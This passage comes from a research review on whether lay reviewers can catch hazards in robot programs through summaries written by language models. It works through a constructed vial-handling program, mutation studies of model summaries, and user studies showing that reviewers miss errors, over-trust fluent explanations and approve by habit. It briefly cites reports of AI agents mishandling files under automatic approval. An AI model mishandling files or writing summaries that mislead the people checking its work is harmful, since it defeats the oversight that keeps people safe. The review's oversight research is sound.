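*Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* likewise offers users the script itself. A declarative, reactive script pairs conditions with responses instead of listing steps in order. That might suit reviewers who think in rules such as "if someone comes close, stop", but they would have to work out what happens when two conditions hold at once. Only an experiment with lay readers would show whether the benefit outweighs this difficulty.

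### Fixed rules compared with a model

The main advantage of deterministic conversion is that engineers can find out in advance what it will leave out. For example, if the rules print only the name of each movement, no summary will contain a speed, and the engineers can warn reviewers or change the rules. A language model may include the speed in one summary and omit it from the next, so someone would have to check each summary.

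Fixed rules also make changes easy to find. The same code always produces the same blocks, so the software can highlight the one block that differs. This would have helped the Cocobo participant who could not see what an update had changed. A mistake in the rules is more serious than a single bad summary because it affects every program of a certain kind, but it only has to be corrected once.

The rules have to cover every construct a program can contain. This is easy for a language with a dozen commands, and Chen and colleagues needed only hundreds of lines of code for their language rules and translator. It is much harder for arbitrary Python. PRAISE and ADMIRABLE avoid the difficulty by letting the model choose only from known steps, but this limits what the robot can do.

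Literal translation can also overwhelm the reader. A program of 200 lines might become nearly as many blocks, whereas a model could condense it and use words from the reviewer's trade. Fixed rules alone would also not show that the user never asked for a 40 N grip. It would be reasonable to use fixed rules to state the facts and a model to generate comments on them, much as Yuan and colleagues do for general Python programs.

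### The vial program as blocks

The drawing below is a constructed block view of the vial program, with one block for each line of code. It uses ADMIRABLE's word "When" for a condition. Clicking "settings" would open a panel with the remaining parameters.

```
[ Find all: glass vial ]
[ Repeat for each vial ]
    [ Repeat until holding ]
        [ Pick: vial ]              (settings)
    [ When a person is within 0.5 m, do ]
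        [ Set speed: 0.25 m/s ]
    [ Place: rack ]                 (settings)
```

The settings of the Pick block contain 40 N and 0.8 m/s, and those of the Place block contain 0.8 m/s.

| Safety-relevant fact | Where a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|
| 1. The arm picks at 0.8 m/s | Hidden in the settings of Pick |
| 2. The grip force is 40 N | Hidden in the settings of Pick |
| 3. The arm retries without limit | Visible, but only as a loop with no limit written on it |
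| 4. A person counts as near at 0.5 m | Visible on the When block |
| 5. The program checks for a person once per vial, after the pick | Visible from the position of the When block |
| 6. The arm places at 0.8 m/s even with a person near | Visible only to someone who opens the settings of Place and knows the override rule |
| 7. If there are no vials, the program ends without a message | Visible only as the absence of a block for that case |

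Every block describes the code accurately, so the view doesn't contradict itself. But the only speed it shows is 0.25 m/s, and the arm never moves at that speed. The speed the arm actually uses is in the settings.

The word "When" may make fact 5 harder to see. Gargioni prefers it to "If" because it is closer to the user's language. But in ordinary speech, "when a person is near, slow down" usually describes a rule that always applies, whereas this block checks only once, after the pick.

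Different conversion rules would improve the view. If they put the settings on the face of each block, 0.25 m/s would appear directly above 0.8 m/s, and a reader who has never programmed might ask which speed applies. The rules could print "no limit" on any loop that lacks one. They could also mark the Set speed block as having no effect, but only if the engineer who writes them knows about the override and thinks to include the marking.

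ADMIRABLE's own blocks would show less than this drawing. Gargioni describes no block category for setting the arm's speed, and the gripping force would be stored in the vial's entry.

### The systems side by side

The table includes the constructed vial blocks because none of the other systems uses fixed rules to describe separate code.

| View | What makes it | What the robot runs | What it hides |
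|---|---|---|---|
| Cocobo, step list | Language model | Separate code, written afterwards | Every choice the model makes while writing the code |
| Cocobo, flowchart | Language model, with a script for the drawing | Separate code | Actual parameters, replaced by prose |
| CAPIRCI, blocks | Fixed rules | The blocks' data | Grip force, approach distance, recorded paths |
| Gargioni and Fogli's system and ADMIRABLE, blocks | Fixed rules, from a task description that a model fills in | The blocks' data, through a template | Grip force, approach distance, recorded paths, the template's own behaviour |
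| PRAISE, blocks | Fixed rules, from a task description that a model fills in | The blocks' data, through a template | Mixing height, speed in physical units |
| Robot Skill Language | Language model, which writes the program itself | The program, after translation by fixed rules | Grip force, movement speed, units |
| VeBot's control language | Language model, which writes the program itself | The program, parts of which the model may rewrite during the run | Grip force, movement speed, units, later rewrites |
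| Vial program, constructed blocks | Fixed rules | Separate code | Force and speeds in settings, the override rule |

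## Whether speeds, loops and edge cases survive in the summary

Since a language model's summaries vary, each one needs its own score. Take this constructed summary of the vial program:

> The robot picks up each vial and places it in the rack, slowing down when a person is near.

It states none of the seven safety-relevant facts. It omits six of them and contradicts the other, because the arm places the vial at 0.8 m/s whether or not a person is near. A step list, also constructed, looks much more thorough:

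1. Find all the glass vials.
2. Pick up each vial at 0.8 m/s with a grip of 40 N.
3. If a person is within 0.5 m, slow to 0.25 m/s.
4. Place the vial in the rack.

| Safety-relevant fact | One sentence | Step list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The arm picks at 0.8 m/s | Omitted | Stated |
| 2. The grip force is 40 N | Omitted | Stated |
| 3. The arm retries without limit | Omitted | Omitted |
| 4. A person counts as near at 0.5 m | Omitted | Stated |
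| 5. The program checks for a person once per vial, after the pick | Omitted | Omitted |
| 6. The arm places at 0.8 m/s even with a person near | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| 7. If there are no vials, the program ends without a message | Omitted | Omitted |

Coverage is the share of a program's safety-relevant facts that its summary states correctly. The sentence's coverage is 0/7, and the step list's is 3/7, or about 43%.

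Some of these scores are judgement calls. The step list puts the check for a person after the pick, so a generous scorer might give it some credit for fact 5. But the list doesn't rule out that the robot watches for people the whole time, and many readers would probably assume it does. Anyone who compares summaries by coverage has to decide in advance how to score such cases and apply the same rule to each summary.

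Contradictions need a separate count because coverage doesn't distinguish a false statement from a missing one. Deleting step 3 would also remove the half-metre threshold, lowering coverage to 2/7. Yet the shorter list is arguably safer, because a reviewer who has read nothing about people might ask what happens when somebody walks up, while one who has read that the arm slows down has no reason to ask. Coverage is also unaffected by false statements about anything outside the seven facts, such as a claim that the arm returns to a resting position at the end.

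### Correct summaries that leave things out

Researchers who score code summaries often check only for false statements. In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) have a language model check every sentence of a summary for four kinds of error: wrong names, wrong data types, wrong functionality, and content that is irrelevant or unsupported by the code. The score is the share of these checks that the summary passes. The step list above would fail one check out of 16 and score about 0.94. "The robot picks up each glass vial and places it in the rack" would score 1, the maximum, even though its coverage is 0/7. The formula works as designed, but a summary can score high without giving a reviewer the facts.

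Bae and colleagues chose the four kinds of error by having three people review 300 summaries that older models, including GPT-4, had written of functions from real Python and Java projects. Wrong functionality made up 35% of the errors, often because the model had ignored or misread another function that the code depended on. The vial program's override rule is a dependency of this kind. Another 33% was ungrounded content, such as a purpose or use that nobody could verify from the code. In a robot summary, this might be a remark that the arm handles the vials gently.

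Recent models make far fewer false statements, at least about short pieces of code. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes an audit of 210 explanations that GPT-5.4 wrote about 30 functions. One reviewer rated 97.6% fully correct and the other 99.5%, and both rated the rest partly correct. The two reviewers rated only 58% and 66% of the explanations from a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, fully correct. A laboratory that keeps its programs on its own computers for confidentiality may have to use a smaller model, and so may get less accurate summaries.

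The reviewers in that audit recorded completeness separately from correctness, so an explanation could be fully correct and still omit something relevant. The explanations were about security weaknesses, and each answered a specific prompt about the function. A general request to describe a program gives the model more freedom in what to leave out.

### Changing the program and comparing summaries

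A researcher can test whether a summary reflects a detail by changing that detail in the code and checking whether the summary changes too. Khatib, Pu and colleagues did this in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*. They made a small deliberate change, called a mutation, to a program's behaviour. They gave the original and mutated versions to a model in separate sessions, each time with the prompt "Explain the following code snippet in plain English." The model passed if a person comparing the two summaries could identify the change.

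One program that researchers used to test GPT-4's summaries was merge sort, a standard method for putting a list in order. It begins by checking whether the list has more than one element. When the researchers changed the 1 to a 2, GPT-4's summary included the new number, so the model passed. When they changed "greater than" to "less than", the summary still described a check for more than one element, so the model failed.

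Khatib and colleagues used three types of mutation:

- Value mutations change a constant or parameter. In the vial program, the grip might go from 40 N to 4 N.
- Decision mutations change an arithmetic or logical operator, so that the arm might slow down only when a person is *farther* away than half a metre.
- Statement mutations remove, repeat or reorder lines. One of these could delete the check for a person.

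The first experiment used a November 2023 version of GPT-4, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. It covered 324 mutations of 12 Python programs. GPT-4 passed on 76.5% of the mutations in programs with a single function, 33.3% in those with a single class (a bundle of related functions and data), 28.4% in those with several classes, and 17.3% in programs that also ran several tasks at once. It also did worse on longer programs. The median length was 60 lines for programs in which the change was identifiable and 116 for the others. Whether the mutation was near the beginning, middle or end made no significant difference.

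The drop for programs that run several tasks at once could matter for robots, which might monitor a sensor while moving an arm. The vial program is more like the single functions, on which even the old model did fairly well.

The second experiment used 50 human-written programs, with one mutation of each type per program. Khatib and colleagues gave the same 150 mutations to GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025.

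| Type of mutation | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 58% | 92% |
| Decision | 44% | 88% |
| Statement | 46% | 76% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-5.2 improved on every mutation type but still failed on 22 mutations, 12 of which involved statements. Each type had only 50 mutations, and the gap between values and statements is eight programs, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

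### How the summaries failed

Khatib and colleagues found that the summaries failed in two ways, which correspond to omission and contradiction. Some were too abstract. In one program, a function finds the group an item belongs to and returns the result. The mutated version returns nothing, which breaks the rest of the program. Both summaries described the search but not what the function returns, so they did not show the change.

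Other summaries described what such a program normally does. The researchers removed a line from merge sort that moves an index to the next element, and GPT-4 still wrote that the program increments the index. Nearly every published version of merge sort includes this step, and the model seems to have described the familiar algorithm instead of the code it was given. In another program, the researchers changed a division to a multiplication, but the summary still described division.

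Text inside the program could have the same effect. One function printed each customer's name and the money in their wallet, with the amount labeled "Wallet: ". The mutated version printed the contents of the shopping cart but kept the label, and GPT-4 still wrote that the function lists wallet balances. Similarly, a robot program that prints "Slowing down for operator" could lead a model to report that the arm slows down when it doesn't.

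In more than 48% of the cases it passed, GPT-5.2 not only described the mutation but also used words such as "bug" or "incorrect". Such warnings would be very useful to a reviewer, but the programs were mostly solutions to programming problems, where a change often breaks a well-known method. Robot programs contain fewer such clues. For example, a 40 N grip looks no more like a bug than a 30 N grip without information about how much force the glass can withstand.

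### What 92% would mean for the vial program

The mutation results don't transfer directly to robot programs. All the code was Python, and none of it controlled a robot. The newer model was also tested mostly on single functions, which Khatib and colleagues consider a best case. They expect it to do worse on more complex code, though probably not as badly as GPT-4.

The comparison was also easier than a reviewer's task. The researchers could put two summaries side by side, and they probably knew what to look for because they had made the mutations themselves. A reviewer sees only one summary, so if it leaves out the grip force, the reviewer has no second version that would reveal the omission.

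A summary can be incomplete even when each fact is likely to be conveyed. If a summary has a 92% chance of conveying each of the vial program's seven facts (GPT-5.2's rate for values), and the facts are independent, the chance that it conveys all seven is 0.92⁷, or about 56%. At the overall rate of 85.3%, the chance would be about 33%.

The independence assumption is probably wrong, since a model that writes a detailed summary is likely to include detail throughout. Without that assumption, a 92% rate per fact means that anywhere from 44% to 92% of summaries could keep every fact. The share is 44% if no summary loses more than one fact, and 92% if the facts always survive or disappear together. The 92% rate is also optimistic here, because facts such as the missing retry limit are not values.

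### Long files

A more basic problem with longer programs is that a model may leave out whole parts. Dhulshette, Shah and Kulkarni (2025), in *Hierarchical Repository-Level Code Summarization for Business Applications Using Local LLMs*, gave models complete files of telecommunications business software, with 762 functions and 704 variables in total, and checked by hand which of these appeared in the summaries. Llama-3.2 missed about 11% of the functions and 24% of the variables, while GPT-4 missed 9% and 11%.

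The scoring behind these figures was lenient. Dhulshette and colleagues counted a function as present if the summary gave even part of its purpose, so a summary could mention a function that moves the arm, leave out its speed, and still get full credit. Both models are now old, and a seven-line program is short. But generated robot programs can contain functions that the model defined while writing the program, and a variable missing from the summary might be the one that holds the gripping force.

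Dhulshette and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the work. Ordinary software parses each file into a syntax tree and divides it into functions, variables and other units, and a model summarizes each unit. They combine these into a file summary, so no unit can go missing before that step. They then combine the file summaries into a package summary, but leave out the details of individual units, which a reviewer of robot programs would need.

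### Summaries that depend on names

A model can also produce a good summary largely from the names in the code. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced informative names with uninformative ones without changing what the programs did. On a set of Python classes, GPT-4o's score for summarizing a whole class fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. DeepSeek V3 had the smallest drop of the four models, from 87.7 to 76.7.

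One class implemented Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognized the game and described how a player wins when the code had its original names, but without them it described updates to a grid line by line and never identified the game. The scores changed much less on solutions to competitive programming problems, where most names are already only a letter or two long.

The grades do not show that speeds and conditions disappear along with the names. GPT-4o graded the summaries on several criteria, including whether they captured the purpose of the code, and a line-by-line account does poorly on that. Such an account might even be better for someone who wants to know how fast the arm moves. A second result from Le and colleagues, on predicting a program's output, is more worrying. Names have no effect on the output, yet without them the share of correct first predictions fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on the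 Python classes and from 85.4% to 71.2% on the competition code.

The plain function names in a robot's library usually improve a summary. But a model that relies on the name `set_speed` will get fact 6 wrong, even though nobody chose the name to mislead.

### Numerical parameters

The evidence that details survive in a summary is strongest for numbers. GPT-5.2 scored 92% on value mutations, its highest rate, and values were also the easiest type for GPT-4 on the human-written programs. This is probably because a model can copy a number straight from the code. Summaries of robot programs may do somewhat worse, because a changed constant in a familiar algorithm is easier to notice than a changed speed.

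A summary can keep a number but reverse the comparison it belongs to. In *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations with Large Language Models*, Sarsa, Denny and colleagues (2022) examined 20 explanations by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. One program checked a car's speed, and Codex often explained the condition `speed > 100` as "if speed is less than 100". A summary of the vial program with the same mistake would describe the arm as slowing down only when nobody is near. GPT-5.2's 88% on decision mutations suggests that newer models handle comparisons much better, but a check that only looks for "0.5 m" in the summary would miss this error.

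Of the 20 Codex explanations, 90% addressed every part of the code, but only 117 of their 174 lines (67%) were correct. Coverage here includes only correct statements, so an explanation can mention every part of a program without covering all of it.

Sometimes people instruct the model to leave the numbers out. In their prompt for variables, Dhulshette and colleagues told the model to explain a value without disclosing it. That may suit an overview of business software, but if a robot company reused such a prompt, a reviewer could read that a variable limits the gripping force without learning that the limit is 40 N. Once engineers notice the problem, they can easily correct it by removing the instruction or having ordinary software insert the values.

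### Loops

The evidence on loops is less direct and mostly older. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations?*, tested models on intermediate code, which compilers produce between the source code and the machine's instructions. In this form, a loop is a jump back to an earlier instruction, with no word such as `while` to mark it. Asked to draw the possible paths through 164 programs, GPT-4 reproduced only 9 of the 125 connections that form loops.

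The models' summaries usually got the inputs and outputs right but often left out how the code repeats steps and which steps depend on a condition. In a related test, a model recognized that a program sorted a list of words but skipped the earlier step that removes words with an odd number of letters. A similar error with the vial program would be to recognize the pick-and-place task but miss the check for a person.

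Jiang and colleagues gave the models intermediate code, which is harder for them to interpret than ordinary code. When GPT-4 had to predict whether statements about a program's results were true, it got all of them right for 72% of the programs in C++ but only 36% in intermediate code. The format of the summaries may also explain some of the omissions. The prompt required one sentence per function, in a fixed form covering its inputs, what it does and its output, and prohibited other comments, which left little room to explain a loop. A template for robot summaries could cause the same problem if it gives each action a line but no space for how often the action repeats.

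Even when a model mentions a loop, it can misstate what happens when the loop ends. Codex sometimes wrote that a program ends when the user enters a certain value, although only the loop ended and the remaining lines still ran. In a summary of a robot program, the same mistake would lead a reviewer to expect the arm to stop when it is about to start its next movement.

The closest evidence for current models is GPT-5.2's 76% on statement mutations. Some of these mutations affect loops, for example by removing a line that moves on to the next element, but Khatib and colleagues do not give a separate rate for loops. A recent model would probably mention the inner loop of the vial program, perhaps as "keeps trying until it holds the vial". It is less certain to say that the loop has no limit. A careful reader could infer this from "keeps trying until", but the phrase suggests persistence more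 than a hazard.

### Edge cases

The evidence is weakest for edge cases, such as an empty bench or a value exactly at a threshold. None of these experiments measured how often a summary mentions a case that the program fails to handle.

In an example from Sarsa and colleagues, Codex explained a speeding program as setting one fine for speeds above 120, another for speeds between 100 and 120, and no fine below 100. The explanation left out speeds of exactly 100 and 120. This gap is small for a car, but a robot that counts parts or compares a sensor reading with a round number could reach the exact threshold much more often.

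Unhandled cases are a greater problem, because there is no line of code to describe. A researcher can approximate them with mutation testing, by deleting the lines that handle an empty bench and comparing the summaries from before and after. But the first summary mentions the empty bench, so its absence from the second is easy to see. The vial program never contained such lines, so there is no original to compare it with. A model would have to infer, without any code for the case, that the bench might be empty and that the summary should mention it.

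GPT-5.2 often remarks on bugs, which suggests that newer models can do more than paraphrase the code they receive. It is unclear whether they would also flag a program that runs without errors but does nothing when it finds no vials, since the user might have wanted that behaviour.

Prompts that explicitly ask for edge cases would probably help. When Dhulshette and colleagues replaced a general request for a summary with a list of required items, including the function's steps and side effects, the completeness score for Llama-3's summaries rose from 0.74 to 0.89 out of 1. Two other models improved by similar amounts. A language model assigned these scores, and the list did not include unhandled cases. Still, a prompt for robot programs could require answers to "What happens if the robot finds no object?" and "When does it stop trying?", and reviewers would at least see if either was left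 blank.

### Robot and controller code

No published study appears to have measured how accurately language models summarize robot programs or industrial controller code, and no one seems to have repeated the mutation experiment with the strongest models of late 2026. The closest work on industrial code concerns other tasks. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025) is about using models to modify programs in RAPID, the language of ABB's robots. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) presents an assistant that explains and debugs controller code in a chat, but it is for engineers, who can check an explanation against the code.

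*PLCWorld* (2026) tests generated controller programs, though not summaries of them, on 100 tasks in a simulated plant. One program passed the checks generated for it but could not complete its task, because the program and the checks relied on the same wrong interpretation of a sensor signal. A summary could repeat a program's error in the same way. A model that wrongly treats `set_speed` as a limit on every later movement may write the vial program on that assumption and then state in the summary that the arm slows down.

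## What non-programmers notice when they review a summary

A summary of the vial program may state that the gripper holds the glass with 40 N. This helps only if the reviewer reads the line, suspects that 40 N is too much for a thin vial, and objects. Coverage measures what the summary contains, so the chance of catching a hazard depends on a second factor as well:

**P(caught) = P(stated) × P(noticed if stated)**

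P(stated) is the probability that the summary states the hazard. P(noticed if stated) is the probability that a reviewer who gets such a summary recognizes the hazard and raises it. Even a complete summary helps little if the reviewer skims it.

The formula assumes that reviewers never catch a hazard the summary omits. That is slightly too pessimistic, since an experienced operator might ask, unprompted, what happens when the bench is empty. A fuller formula would add a term for such questions, but the evidence from lay readers suggests the term would be small.

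### Marketing professionals and hand-corrected explanations

No published experiment seems to have measured how often lay reviewers notice a hazard in the summary of a robot program. The closest one, *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), is about marketing data. It recruited graduates who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience in programming or data science. A language model analyzed 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical TV company by writing and running code. The participants read only a prose explanation of its methods and results, and had to list the shortcomings.

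This review was easier than an ordinary one in several ways. Virk and Liu corrected the explanations by hand wherever they did not match the code, so false summaries cannot explain the flaws people missed. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants first had to restate the method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

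The first survey had 10 participants and eight tasks, each with at least one known flaw. Participants did not detect any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the safety-critical ones. ("Safety-critical" here means that the flaw could lead to a bad business decision, not to an injury.)

A lack of technical knowledge only partly explains why participants missed flaws. In one task, the model searched for the advertising spend and other settings that would maximize sales, but only within the ranges in the past data. No participant asked why the company couldn't spend more than it had before, a question that requires no technical knowledge. Participants also readily criticized technical matters, which came up in 72.2% of the 79 flaws they reported.

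Another task asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200. The model tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. For a second survey with 18 participants, Virk and Liu broke the prose into clearly separated steps. In half of each participant's tasks, they also added two alternatives to each step, such as a different way of measuring error.

| How participants saw the explanation | Noticed that the model tested only one price |
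|---|---|
| Prose | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

With groups this small, a gap as large as the one between 5 of 10 and 8 of 9 would appear by chance about one time in seven even if layout made no difference. Separate steps substantially improved detection only for this flaw.

Showing alternatives had mixed results. On four tasks, participants who saw them reported the most flaws by a large margin, although those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. On three others, including the pricing task, they reported fewer flaws than participants who saw only the steps. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical. For the vial program, "it could instead stop after three attempts" would probably be more useful to a reviewer than the name of a different motion-planning method.

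### Missing elements

Virk and Liu's participants flagged explicit errors more often than missing elements. Nobody named the variables that the model should have added to predict sales. Most also did not object that an analysis of sales peaks ignored seasonal effects such as holidays, which marketers certainly know about. The pricing flaw was easier to notice because participants could compare the price range in the request with the single price in the explanation.

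Several hazards in the vial program come from things the program leaves out. A summary can state these omissions explicitly so that a reader can object to them. For the retries, it could read "If a pick fails, the arm tries again, and there is no limit on the number of attempts."

For the late check, the summary could read, "The program does not check for people while the arm is picking up a vial." Virk and Liu did not test sentences like this, so it is only a reasonable guess that readers would notice them as often as they notice explicit errors.

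### Multiplying the two rates

GPT-5.2's summaries conveyed changed values 92% of the time. Combining that rate with Virk and Liu's results for the pricing flaw gives an illustrative 46% chance of catching the problem with prose (0.92 × 5/10) and about 82% with separate steps (0.92 × 8/9). Never omitting a value would raise the chance with prose only to 50%, so in this example the layout matters far more than the model's remaining omissions.

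These percentages may not hold for robot programs. The 92% comes from general Python programs, and the other rates come from one flaw in one marketing task. Readers might find a dangerous speed much easier or much harder to recognize than an untested price. The sample is also so small that 5 of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Finally, Virk and Liu's participants knew they were looking for mistakes, but a reviewer at the end of a shift may not be thinking about them.

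### Students who corrected code through explanations

Older evidence is more favorable. In *INTELLIEXPLAIN*, Yan, LaToza and Yao (2024) gave undergraduates 20 small programming tasks that GPT-3.5 had initially got wrong. Half were SQL database queries and half were Python functions. Ten students used an ordinary chat version of the model. Another ten used IntelliExplain, which gave them a short explanation of the code and asked for corrections in plain English.

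For SQL, the model explained the finished query by turning it back into a question. In one example, the original question was how many left-handed winners had taken part in a tennis championship. The query counted only those whose opponents were not left-handed, and the new question included this condition. Someone who knows no SQL can spot the difference by comparing the two questions.

Students using IntelliExplain got correct code in 21.9% of the SQL tasks, compared with 10.3% for students using ordinary chat. For Python, the rates were 51.8% and 26.4%. The IntelliExplain students also needed less time. This is good evidence that people can find and correct errors without reading code, although nearly four in five SQL tasks still failed.

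The explanations probably weren't the only reason IntelliExplain's users did better. They also saw the code's output, which the other group did not. In the Python tasks they could compare it with the expected output, and seven of the ten usually looked there first. A reviewer of a robot program has no such list of correct outputs. The SQL results are the better guide to people who can't read the code, because 18 of the 20 students had no experience with databases, while 19 had taken an introductory Python course.

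Yan and colleagues also checked the first explanation for each task. All 20 described the code accurately, but the error was visible in only five of the ten SQL explanations and seven of the ten Python ones, so no reader could have found it in the other eight.

The ordinary chat group shows why adding more text does not solve the problem. These students asked for a complete line-by-line explanation in over 85% of conversations. Five of the ten later said that the explanations were too long and complex, and many could not understand terms such as "recursion".

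### Robot plans and knowledge of the workplace

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed plain-language plans to 30 people recruited online. The plans were for a robot that moves balls between rooms with two grippers. Half of the plans written by a language model were wrong. On average, participants judged 1.52 out of 2 of these plans correctly, or 76%, compared with 50% for guessing.

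With explanations, the average rose to 1.76. But the explanations told participants whether the plan was right and, if not, which step was wrong, so the improvement shows that people can use a correct verdict, not that a description helps them reach one. Participants still got about one plan in eight wrong. The plans also had no speeds, forces or loops, so the vial program would be a harder test.

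An operator who knows the workplace might notice things that these volunteers could not. For example, a pharmacist knows which powders spill, and a technician knows that colleagues reach across the bench. Virk and Liu acknowledge that their participants might have found more errors in their usual work environment. But the missed holidays suggest that people don't automatically apply what they know when a problem is described in unfamiliar technical language.

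Assumptions about the workplace can also make people less careful. In the *RoboCritics* experiment, Kim and colleagues had 18 people create programs for a robot arm with a language model, and gave half of them automatic warnings about the arm's movements. Participants took collisions seriously because the danger was obvious. One was not worried about high joint speeds because they assumed the robot would normally operate behind protective barriers. That is reasonable in a fenced factory cell but dangerous on an open laboratory bench. If an engineer set the speed on that assumption, the summary could include a line such as "This speed is intended for a robot behind a barrier".

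None of these experiments tested reviewers on programs for their own workplace. That would be one of the more useful experiments, because a lay reviewer's main advantage over an outside programmer is knowing the workplace.

### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

An explanation can also make a reader less likely to object. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an AI system. Participants agreed with wrong answers 78.2% of the time when the answers came alone and 82.8% of the time when they came with a supporting explanation. Explanations also increased agreement with correct answers, from 67.2% to 78.2%.

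Explanations had a larger effect on whether participants would ask follow-up questions. When the answer was wrong, the share who said they were likely to ask one fell from 65.3% without an explanation to 27.6% with one. Someone reviewing a robot program who has no more questions is unlikely to discover that a retry limit is missing.

Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. Wrong answers with explanations scored 5.51 out of 7, and correct answers with explanations scored 5.52. These nearly identical scores are a good reason not to treat usefulness ratings, such as those for OVITA's explanations, as evidence that readers can tell a true explanation from a false one.

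Visible contradictions helped participants reject wrong answers. Some explanations of wrong answers contained statements that could not both be true, such as population figures that did not support the conclusion. Participants agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The two conflicting speeds in the vial program could be a similar clue, unless a language model merges them into one fluent sentence about slowing down.

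Links to sources also reduced agreement with wrong answers, from 78.2% to 68.2% when there was no explanation. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Reviewers may be just as unlikely to open a settings panel, so they may miss a grip force that appears only there.

The questions in this experiment were not about code, and a program summary describes actions instead of arguing for an answer. The results apply most directly to summaries that include reassuring reasons, such as "The arm uses a moderate speed to protect the glass." A reviewer needs the actual speed instead of that sentence.

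A better overview can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how users check the work of an AI agent that operates a web browser. In the second, participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart and the most with a view organized around the task's requirements. Cocobo's users had found its flowchart intuitive, but that is evidently different from helping people find errors. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

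For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than users of the old interface that the agent was right.

Programming knowledge does not remove this problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which appears to report that experiment, describes these defects as passing the visible checks but failing in an edge case or violating a less obvious requirement. The vial program's silent ending on an empty bench would fit that description.

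### Repeated approvals

In most of these experiments, participants reviewed a handful of tasks and knew they were being studied. A laboratory reviewer might approve similar vial programs every day for months. The software professionals interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful with permission requests from AI assistants over time. They clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

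Attention can also fall during a single task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a small study in which four software engineers became less engaged as the task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's work. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) reports that participants making maps with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, largely ignored its written summary of its changes.

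Poor prompts make the habit worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. A summary that only repeated the vial program's `set_speed` command would likewise not tell reviewers that the command is ineffective.

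One remedy is to request fewer reviews. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. For robot programs, the software could skip the review when the code, library and stored settings are all identical to a version the reviewer has already approved. Even small changes should be reviewed, because adding one character can turn 4 N into 40 N.

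*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to test whether reviewers still catch them, and rotating people between tasks to prevent fatigue. A laboratory could occasionally insert a summary with an absurd grip force, as long as the software never sends the corresponding program to the robot. If reviewers approve the summary, the laboratory learns that they are approving summaries without properly checking them.

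### Layout, order and questions

The best evidence on what to put on an approval screen comes from office tasks. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions by an AI agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the actions violated a restriction the user had set, for example by sending an auditor a file with data the user wanted to keep private. Each volunteer made 12 decisions on one of four screens.

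| What the screen showed | Approved harmful actions | Approved harmless actions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with exact values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact values, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

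Most of the improvement came from adding information. The final step, which only reorganized that information, may also have helped, but Hossain and colleagues could not rule out that it made no difference. Reorganizing brought no improvement for violations that depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these with each of the last two screens. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions.

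For the vial program, these results support a screen like the invented example below, which assumes that the user asked for the robot to slow down near people.

```
YOU ASKED FOR
  Put the vials in the rack. Slow down when someone is close.

The arm does not slow down when a person is near. It still places vials at 0.8 m/s. The program checks for a person once per vial, after the pick.

If a pick fails, the arm tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. If the robot finds no vials, the program ends without a message.

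VALUES YOU DID NOT CHOOSE
  Grip on the glass: 40 N (about the weight of 4 kg)
  Speed when picking: 0.8 m/s
  A person counts as near at: 0.5 m
```

The screen states all seven safety-relevant facts. The user's own words come first, so the reviewer can compare them with the behavior described directly below. The most dangerous fact comes next, before the reviewer's attention fades. It is stated as a consequence, so the reviewer does not have to work it out from two speeds and a library rule. The ordinary sequence of picking and placing could follow. It provides context but is the part most likely to seem reasonable whatever its details.

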